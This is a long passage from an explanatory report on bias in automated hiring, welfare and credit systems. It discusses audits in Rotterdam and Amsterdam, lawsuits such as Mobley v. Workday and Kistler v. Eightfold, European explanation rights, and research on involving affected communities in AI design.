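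The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person. Because the reporters could run it themselves, they could change one detail in a profile and see how the score changed, then check the pattern against the records of more than 12,000 people the city had investigated. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise a score. Outside queries would have revealed some of this if the city had allowed them, but the training data also let the reporters examine whether the city had enough past cases to justify its scores.

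Rotterdam cooperated more than most authorities do, but the findings still came out six years after the model went into use and two years after the city stopped using it. That was too late to spare anyone an investigation under this model, though the findings could help people argue about the next one.

Amsterdam gave reporters access sooner. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined the welfare model that the city had tried to make fair, and published the results in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged migrants from non-Western countries more often than other people. The developers adjusted the training data to correct this, but in a live trial the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. The journalists' access let the public check the city's account of how it had looked for bias, measured it and acted on the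 result. Such a check is more modest than exposing a scandal, but probably more useful to other cities.

### The case for secrecy

Companies and agencies have real reasons to keep some things private. A rival that learned how a platform ranks candidates could copy the method without paying for the research. This concern applies much less to test results. Competitors would learn very little about how to build a similar product from a table of TalentClue's selection rates by sex and age, and a customer could make such a table a condition of buying, as Galdón-Clavell recommends.

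An auditor can also see confidential material without publishing it, as Bommasani's team did with the pymetrics data. But readers must then trust whoever saw the material. If only one paid auditor has access, nobody else can repeat the work, so this arrangement suits a regulator or several competing research teams better than a single contractor.

Agencies that look for fraud often say that disclosure would help people cheat. The argument is strongest for details that a person can easily change, such as a keyword in a CV or the date of a claim, although a hiring test that applicants can score higher on just by adding a word is a bad test even if it stays secret. The argument is weak for age, sex or disability, and for most of the proxies that matter in an audit, since few people will move house or change how they speak to lower a risk score. An agency could publish the list of inputs and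 the results for each group while keeping its exact thresholds secret.

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because the records in a welfare or hiring audit can cover health, ethnicity and family life. Auditors can work on the owner's premises or receive only totals, but totals can still reveal what happened to members of a very small group. If three disabled people applied for a job and the published selection rate for disabled applicants is zero, anyone who knows that one of them applied can tell that she was turned down. Publication can therefore expose the same groups whose treatment is hardest to measure, and it is better for a regulator with a duty of confidentiality to examine their cases than to publish the data on a website.

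Fear of lawsuits probably explains some of the secrecy that companies attribute to other reasons. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish an audit under a local law. Such protection might lead more employers to publish audits, but it might also prevent rejected applicants from using the best evidence they are likely to get. A legislature would have to decide how much immunity to grant in exchange for more openness. A narrower version might protect employers only if they fixed the problem within a set time.

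### Audits without consequences

More access will achieve little if nobody has to act on what an auditor finds. Birhane, Steed and colleagues made this argument in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), after comparing audits by academics, journalists, civil society, regulators, law firms and consultancies and finding that only some led to any accountability. Galdón-Clavell writes that the survey covered 341 audits and that recurring weaknesses included their scope and how much access stakeholders had. Birhane and her colleagues argue that an audit's design and institutional setting affect whether it changes anything, so a technically excellent study can still fail if it never reaches someone with the power to respond.

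A survey of published audits can miss some consequences of auditing, since a vendor might quietly fix a model after reading a critical paper or drop a product before an audit begins. Local Law 144 relies partly on this kind of pressure. Its supporters expected job seekers to avoid biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones, but market pressure can't do much when customers have no information. The students who looked for audits, with training and half an hour for each employer, usually found nothing, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant's choice.

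DUO's case went further because the government accepted the research findings and had the power to repay students. In New York, an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3, send every notice on time and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The law does not guarantee a rejected applicant a human review, and she would have to rely on some other law to challenge the decision itself.

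## Can affected people challenge a biased system in law?

People have won several court cases against automated systems, mostly by showing that the system was secret, unreliable or untested. This is easier than proving that it treated their group worse.

### Two kinds of discrimination claim

US law gives a rejected job applicant two main ways to claim discrimination. To claim disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, she has to prove the employer's motive. To claim disparate impact, she doesn't have to prove motive, but she has to show that a particular practice puts her group at a significant disadvantage. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, which Duke Power failed to do in 1971. Even if the employer shows this, she can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer as well and harm her group less.

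Disparate impact claims suit trained models better than claims of intentional discrimination, because a model can pick up a bias that nobody intended. However, applicants who win them usually receive less money. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, applicants can recover lost pay with either kind of claim, but they can get damages for distress only if the discrimination was intentional. Disparate impact claims about age are harder still, because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

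An applicant can start a case without proving all this, but her written complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. If a judge accepts it, the case moves to discovery, when each side can demand documents and data from the other. She therefore needs some evidence of bias before she has any right to the records that would show it best.

### A hundred rejections

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of how far an applicant can pursue a bias claim without seeing the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment platform, and every company turned him down. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, which dismissed the complaint in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). In February 2023 he sued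 Workday instead of the employers.

The court dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) allowed the disparate-impact claims to go ahead. A claimant has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it, and show that the practice caused it.

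Mobley had no figures for other applicants, but Lin accepted Mobley's record of rejections and his allegations that Workday's tools relied on biased training data and on tests that people with depression tend to do badly on. One employer had rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that software had made the decision. Hewlett Packard had turned him down for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor.

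This is weak statistical evidence. If employers make one hire for every 291 applications, the average that recruiters reported, an ordinary applicant would get no job from 100 applications 71 per cent of the time ((290 ÷ 291)¹⁰⁰). An applicant with a 5 per cent chance of passing each first screening would fail all 100 only 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). But that calculation treats the decisions as independent, and the pymetrics data showed that companies sharing a vendor tend to reject the same people. The rejection in the middle of the night is also better evidence of automation than of bias. However, Lin only had to decide whether the claim was plausible, and a much stricter test would end most cases before anyone could examine the data.

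The claim of intentional discrimination failed. Lin agreed that Workday's tools could have inferred Mobley's race from his degree at Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his graduation in 1995. But Mobley offered no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, and under the precedents Lin followed, knowing about a disparity was not enough. A company could therefore measure a bias in its model and leave it in place without being liable for intentional discrimination, though it might still be liable for disparate impact.

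### When the vendor is liable

Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws covered only employers and employment agencies. Lin held that Workday could be liable because the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and because Mobley had plausibly claimed that companies let Workday's software reject applicants or move them forward.

The judge tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. If the employer did not know and the vendor could not be sued, nobody would be liable.

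The ruling does not cover all software. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject those over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin also rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, since he had found the job adverts himself. She was ruling on whether his allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim, so the decision is not evidence that Workday's tools are biased.

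### Fifteen thousand people and no age data

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally on behalf of a group. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes a two-step process. The judge first decides whether the applicants have plausibly claimed to be victims of one common policy. If they have, people in the same position receive a notice and can choose to join. After discovery, the company can ask the judge to break up the group on the grounds that its members' situations differ. If the judge agrees, each person would have to sue alone.

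Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)). Judge Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". More than 15,000 people have joined, or about one in 7,000 even if only 100 million were eligible.

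Lin made several more rulings in 2026, most of them in the applicants' favour. According to HR Dive, she held in March that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees, but dismissed some California-law claims and one disability claim, giving the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them. In June she allowed the rewritten California claims because the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this could let people in other states sue under California law.

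She also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can treat medical leave as a sign of illness and mark the applicant down. Another plaintiff lost a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans only because she had not asked permission to add it. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

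The plaintiffs did much worse when they asked for evidence. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so lawyer–client confidentiality protected the results. Workday had said in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that this did not oblige it to reveal the results. Duane Morris now advises companies to run such tests under a lawyer's direction. This could encourage more testing, but rejected applicants will rarely see the results.

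Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' records of applicants. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) says the decision rested almost entirely on Workday's contracts, under which each employer owns its own data. The plaintiffs can demand the records from employers, but some of the employers they approached told them to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce the reports it had filed with the government on the race and sex of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire. Future plaintiffs may not be able to get such reports, because the EEOC voted in December to stop requiring them.

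Workday then used the missing records to argue against the plaintiffs. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject a separate September request to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, almost six years after Mobley went to the EEOC.

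Workday says that 112 of the employers the plaintiffs named had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. That proves little, because nearly all applicants are rejected either way, and the question is whether older people did worse where the features were on. Workday's argument that each customer sets up the features differently is stronger, since the pymetrics models showed adverse impact in some jobs and not in others. But if every job needed its own case, many cases would have too few applicants for a statistical test to detect even a large gap between groups.

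### Asking for the file instead

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold* do not need to prove bias. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring company Eightfold in California in January 2026, and the case has since moved to federal court. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for letting people see and correct their credit records. The law also covers reports on a person's character or "personal characteristics" that employers use in hiring.

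Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold collects information on applicants from their applications and online sources, then scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers often discard lower-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications. If these scores are consumer reports, Eightfold must follow the Act's disclosure rules and let applicants see and dispute the information it holds on them.

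The plaintiffs don't have to show that the scores disadvantage any group. They could also win large damages, which National Law Review puts at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. One violation for each of a million applicants would come to between $100 million and $1 billion.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says it works with data that candidates chose to share or its customers provided. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The result may depend on where the data came from, because a firm that only compares a CV with a job advert looks much less like a credit bureau than one that compiles its own profiles. The plaintiffs cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that supports their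 reading, but the bureau withdrew it in 2025.

Even a complete victory would give each applicant only her own file. She could correct a wrong job title or a qualification that the software missed, but she couldn't compare her score with anyone else's. If thousands of applicants got their files and pooled them, researchers could look for a disparity, and that may be the most useful effect of the case for people who suspect bias.

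### Federal retreat and state laws

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. The EEOC had supported Mobley, but in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as possible (Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025)). The EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money.

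*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further, arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, and that 14 state attorneys general responded. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley has, but they have lost an agency that could demand an employer's records during an investigation without first persuading a judge that the claim was plausible.

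Some states, by contrast, have added protections. Since October 2025, California's civil-rights rules have explicitly covered automated hiring systems and required employers to keep the related records for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim (Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Applicants there still have to show that they suffered discrimination.

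Other states' laws offer affected people less help. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Colorado had planned a broad law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, also enforceable only by the attorney general. The state replaced that law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect.

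### Secret scores in government decisions

People can also challenge a government under the US Constitution, which forbids the state to take away a person's liberty or property without due process. This usually includes a fair chance to answer the case against them. Two courts reached different results when they applied this rule to secret scores, and neither case required the person to prove bias against a group.

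In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS risk scores. He argued that he could not test their accuracy while the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used for the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

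But Loomis couldn't check how the company weighted those answers, which outsiders still argue about. The court instead required sentencing reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are. A judge who reads that warning still can't tell whether the score overstates a particular defendant's risk.

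Teachers in Houston had more success challenging a private company's software, which their school district used to rate them by their pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, but the company treated its method as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to proceed because, without the underlying data and code, they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He did not order the company to reveal its secrets, reasoning that if the district wanted to dismiss teachers based on scores, it could choose a method they could check. The district settled that October, agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable, and paid the teachers' legal fees of $237,000.

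Houston's teachers had two advantages over Loomis. The score could be the main reason for a dismissal, and a school district can manage without a rating system more easily than a court can reopen years of sentences. The teachers' success did not establish bias, however, and the judge rejected their equal-protection claim.

Some European challengers have won in a similar way. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud, after privacy groups and two individuals sued. The state had kept the risk model secret, and the court held that the law did not protect people's private lives well enough. The same year, England's Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face the police had scanned in public. Bridges did not have to show that the facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex, because the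 police had a legal duty to consider equality and had never checked.

For people who cannot see inside a system, the most promising legal claim may be that a public agency failed to check it for bias. The agency has to show what it did to look for bias, so missing evidence counts against the agency rather than the claimant. Private companies mostly have no such duty.

### European rights to an explanation

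European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person affected can usually ask for a human to review it, and can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, argued that these rules did not apply to it because it only produced scores and the banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. As in Lin's ruling on Workday, the company that made the software could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its customer made the decisions.

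In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of which of her data the scoring company had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the scoring company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

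The second ruling entitles people to far more than an unexplained refusal, and trade secrecy is no longer enough on its own to deny them an explanation. But the explanation the court described is a counterfactual, which can be accurate and still hide a difference in treatment between groups. To claim discrimination, the woman would have to rely on another area of European law.

EU equality law can help a claimant who lacks information. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, women at a Danish company could not tell how it set their pay. The Court of Justice ruled that if women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its opaque pay system did not discriminate. Under the same rule, a claimant who could show a similar gap in a hiring model's results would not have to explain how the model works. She would still need figures to show the gap, and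 in *Meister* (2012) the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. However, a national court can treat a refusal to give any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to help make a decision that seriously affects someone. That person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Unlike the data protection rules, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so an employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter approve the software's choices.

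Most duties for these systems, including those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027. Bans on a few practices, such as most emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86, because it is outside the postponed chapter but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. The Commission has also dropped a proposed AI liability law that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems to people who claimed that one had harmed them.

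### Public registers and rights nobody can use

Governments have been quicker to list their AI systems than to let people challenge them. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) ask who is affected by a system, what harm anyone tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to put things right. Their title, *Between Niti and Nyaya*, comes from the Sanskrit words the economist Amartya Sen used for formal rules (*niti*) and what those rules deliver to people (*nyaya*). A register of AI systems can include who is affected and what harm is tracked without including where to complain or who can put things right.

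A government framework can give an agency a duty without giving affected people a right to enforce it. North Carolina's framework for AI in government directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to send the notice, its superiors can object, but the framework gives the person who should have received it no right to challenge the failure.

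Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 documents from 19 states, with help from a language model, and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They found that North Carolina's duties to record its systems were in force, but its AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting decisions were still only advisory. The state's 2026 plan assigns owners and dates to the unfinished work, so stronger rights may follow. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to notify people and let them opt out of AI. Its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept those for a list of systems, human oversight and appeals.

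The paper also cites a study that describes Canada's federal AI register as visibility without contestability, meaning that people can look up a system but cannot use the register to contest its decisions about them. However, a separate Canadian directive requires federal departments to tell people how they can challenge an automated decision, and people can ask a court to review one. Similarly, a benefits claimant in North Carolina may be able to appeal under ordinary rules that do not mention AI. Gaikwad and colleagues studied rules rather than outcomes, so their work does not show how many people fail to get a wrong decision corrected.

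A register can make a challenge possible even if it gives people no rights. If DUO's risk profile had appeared in one, the students' lawyers would have known what to ask for. The table shows who can use the main laws and policies discussed here.

| Law or policy | Who can use it | What they can get | Is proof of a group disparity needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate-impact law on hiring | Applicants and the EEOC | Lost pay, a change in the practice | Yes |
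| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The person in the report, and regulators | Their file, corrections, damages | No |
| US due process | A person whose liberty, job or benefits the government takes away | A fairer procedure | No |
| EU data protection law | The person the decision affects, and regulators | An explanation, often human review | No |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | The person the decision affects | An explanation | No |
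| Texas AI law | The state attorney general | Fines, a court order | No, but intent is |
| North Carolina's framework | Government agencies | Notice, if the agency sends it | No |
| Canada's AI register | Anyone | Information about a system | No |

### Time, money and remedies for one person

Someone who has a right to sue can easily run out of time, because bias in a model often takes years to surface, as it did at DUO. A US job applicant generally has to complain to the EEOC within 180 days of being rejected, or 300 days in states with their own enforcement agency. If an employer rejects her in January and a newspaper reveals in December that its software is biased, she has missed both deadlines. Courts sometimes extend them for people who could not have known about the discrimination, but she would have to argue for an extension before a judge considered the bias itself.

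Cost rules out many of the remaining cases. To show a disparity, an applicant needs records on hundreds of other people and an expert to analyse them. This costs about the same whether she is suing for herself or for thousands, and few lawyers would take it on for one person's lost wages. Even Mobley's group case has strained its lawyers. In January 2026 they disputed a judge's accusation that they had caused unreasonable delays, and said they were in talks to bring in other lawyers and the AARP Foundation, which represents older people (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026)). If Lin breaks up the age group in March, most of the 15,000 members will probably drop their claims.

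People who win alone may also change nothing for anyone else. A bank can have an employee reconsider one woman's loan and approve it, then keep using the same model for the next applicant. Companies have a reason to settle such cases early, since a private settlement is cheaper than a public ruling and often keeps the evidence secret. The Houston settlement, however, protected teachers who had never gone to court, because the teachers who sued had joined with their union to challenge the district's policy.

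## How does leaving affected communities out of design make bias harder to see?

Lawsuits and complaints begin after a system has harmed someone. By then its developers have decided what it predicts, what the records contain and which mistakes to test for, and those decisions limit the evidence of bias available later. People who live with a system's results might have chosen differently, but developers often consult only the staff who will operate it. The ACLU (2021) objected that draft guidance on AI bias from NIST, the US standards agency, recommended consulting experts and "end users" without naming the communities that AI tools affect. For example, the end user of a tool that screens reports of child mistreatment is the caseworker, not the family that could lose a child.

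### Five choices that can hide a bias

What a developer chooses to predict depends on what the developer thinks the problem is. The makers of the US health-care tool used cost to measure need, so accurate predictions of cost looked like success. Planners in Denver nearly made a similar mistake in the 1960s, according to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). They assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. Residents told them that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare or salary cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to create credit institutions instead. A model trained to pick the residents most in need of lessons could have been equally accurate for every group, and its results still would not have shown that the lessons were the wrong idea.

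Developers also choose which facts to record and which groups to compare. Amsterdam tested Smart Check, the welfare model it abandoned after a live trial, for bias by sex and nationality but not by whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people. A parent on welfare might well have suggested that comparison, since an older scorecard used in the city had counted parenthood as a risk factor. The reporters could not have found the gap if the city had kept no record of who had children.

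Someone must then decide which errors are serious. The table shows four ways to compare the results of Smart Check's first version across groups, using figures from Lighthouse Reports. "Wrongly" means the application did not need investigating.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the group that the model wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
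| Share flagged among people who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the last measure, Dutch applicants had more reason to complain. City officials chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a defensible choice, but an applicant whose papers are in order might care more about her own chance of being flagged. In these data, about 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 53 per cent of Dutch applicants did not need investigating. Suppose the city had cut the non-Dutch share of wrongful flags to 13.7 per cent, the same as the Dutch share. The model would still have flagged

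13.7 ÷ 40.3 = 34 per cent

of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch ones. The city's measure would have shown no gap.

Some developers never test for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency, CNAF, said it had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam's model used people's command of Dutch as an input, so a welfare recipient who spoke little Dutch would have had an obvious reason to ask for a test.

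Complaints could still expose a bias that the tests missed, but only if they reach someone who can connect them. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) explains that people in Rotterdam did not know whether or why the model had flagged them. So a mother whom investigators visited could complain about the visit but not about the model. If a city files every such complaint under a caseworker's name, it will have no complaints about its model and may conclude that the model works well.

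The organization that receives a complaint may also treat the person complaining as the problem. Arnstein describes a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. When he complained to the board of a local anti-poverty agency, it invited him to child-care classes instead of investigating the hospital.

### How far apart are developers and the public?

Surveys give a rough idea of the gap between the people who build AI and everyone else. In a Pew Research Center survey, 27 per cent of AI experts and 18 per cent of US adults thought that AI design took Black adults' views into account, according to TheHub.news' *AI Doesn't Speak for Everyone*. For Hispanic adults' views, the figures were 25 and 17 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that, among the experts, women were far less likely than men to say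 that designers accounted well for women's perspectives. These results measure perceived rather than actual influence.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed practitioners and members of the public about one design choice, the use of copyrighted work as training data. Of 76 practitioners, 31 per cent thought companies should be free to train on such work without consent, compared with 4 per cent of 212 members of the public. The researchers recruited people through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact figures may not hold for either population, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

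### Arnstein's ladder

Asking people for their views may not give them any influence. Arnstein drew on three US federal programmes to create a ladder that ranks forms of participation by how much power they give to people who usually have little. The table starts at the top of the ladder, with the forms that give the most power.

| Rung | Arnstein's category | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control | Citizen power | Run the programme |
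| Delegated power | Citizen power | Hold most of the seats where decisions happen |
| Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate with officials and make trade-offs |
| Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions that officials may ignore |
| Informing | Tokenism | Hear about plans, usually with no way to reply |
| Therapy | Non-participation | Attend sessions meant to correct their own behaviour |
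| Manipulation | Non-participation | Lend their names to plans that officials have already made |

Arnstein uses the Pennsylvania father's child-care classes as an example of therapy. Her example of consultation is surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most did not know what else was possible and assumed a small request had the best chance. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was an option. A developer who asks people to choose between two versions of a screening tool could misread their answers in the same way, because the question doesn't let them say they would prefer more caseworkers.

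Arnstein meant the ladder to be provocative and acknowledged that it simplifies. People within both the powerful and the powerless groups want different things, and she thought real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder also ranks power without measuring results. A community could fully control a model and still not notice that it treats a minority within the community badly.

### What reviews of AI projects found

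In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues condensed the ladder and other theories into a four-step scale that runs from consulting people to letting them own the project. They applied it to 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved. Most projects were at the consulting end.

All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the system's scope and purpose. Eight also let them contribute to technical choices such as the model's inputs, its objective or the score at which it flags someone. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. Only three projects involved community members from start to finish, and one interviewee said that by "participatory" they meant two hours of involvement.

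None of the projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers, since if a community had talked developers out of using AI, there would probably be no paper about designing it. The other figures are better evidence that people seldom influenced the choices that can hide a bias. But they cover only research published up to 2023, and companies may have involved people in ways they never wrote up.

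*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection, gives a more hopeful picture. It catalogues 131 projects from an earlier review and further searches, and classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, but only 6 as public consultation. The table shows the stages at which people took part, and one project can count towards several stages.

| Stage | Projects |
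|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

In Mushkani's catalogue, 65 per cent of projects involved people in defining the problem, while only 10 per cent of Delgado's projects let them influence scope and purpose. This difference does not show that practice improved that much in three years, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. That excluded most of the weak consultation that Delgado and colleagues counted. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and half of the projects were in North America or Europe. The catalogue is good evidence that stronger forms of participation are possible, but it does not show how common they are. In both reviews, people rarely took part in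 building the model itself.

### One model for many uses

A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can work out whom to invite to take part in the design. This is harder for the developer of a general-purpose language model, because other companies will later use the model to rank CVs, answer benefit claimants or summarise medical appointments. When the developer chooses the training data, nobody knows who all the affected people will be.

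Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that affected communities face a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far they can shape a model meant for almost everything. They reviewed how developers had sought outside views. Workers who compare pairs of answers to train a reward model can only choose between outputs, and the developer sets the goals. Experts who try to make a model misbehave can report problems, but the developer decides what to do about them.

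Anthropic went further in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. It asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a model, then trained the model on those with wide support. It left out more divisive principles, such as whether to put the individual or the collective good first. Requiring wide support can work against small groups. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 includes about 10 of its members. If all 10 rejected a principle that everyone else supported, it would still pass with 99 per cent of the vote. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly warns that reward models can erase minority views by merging everyone's preferences into one score.

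General questions are also hard to answer well. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher asked whether being respectful matters more than conveying clear intentions. She could say much more about a particular tutoring tool in her own classroom, including which pupils it would serve poorly.

They therefore propose that communities take part at two further levels, between the general model and its users. For a tool that transcribes doctors' appointments, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, test for known risks such as poor care for Black mothers, and adapt a shared medical model. Each clinic and its patients could then decide whether to use it. This would let people who know the risks choose the test cases, but the examples are hypothetical, and the medical model would still inherit whatever the general model had learned. Patient groups also have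 little influence over the company that makes the general model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that people affected by the leading AI companies' decisions to release models have no practical way to contest those decisions.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public continually help revise the principles that guide a model's training. Unlike a single poll, this would let people respond to problems they had met once the model was in use, though the organisers would still have to reconcile views from very different settings.

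### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built its own welfare model for one purpose and knew whom it would affect, so it had none of the usual excuses for ignoring bias. The fullest account is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Officials hoped that a model would flag fewer people and find more real errors. They also wanted to spare people debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city estimated that the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4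 million a year.

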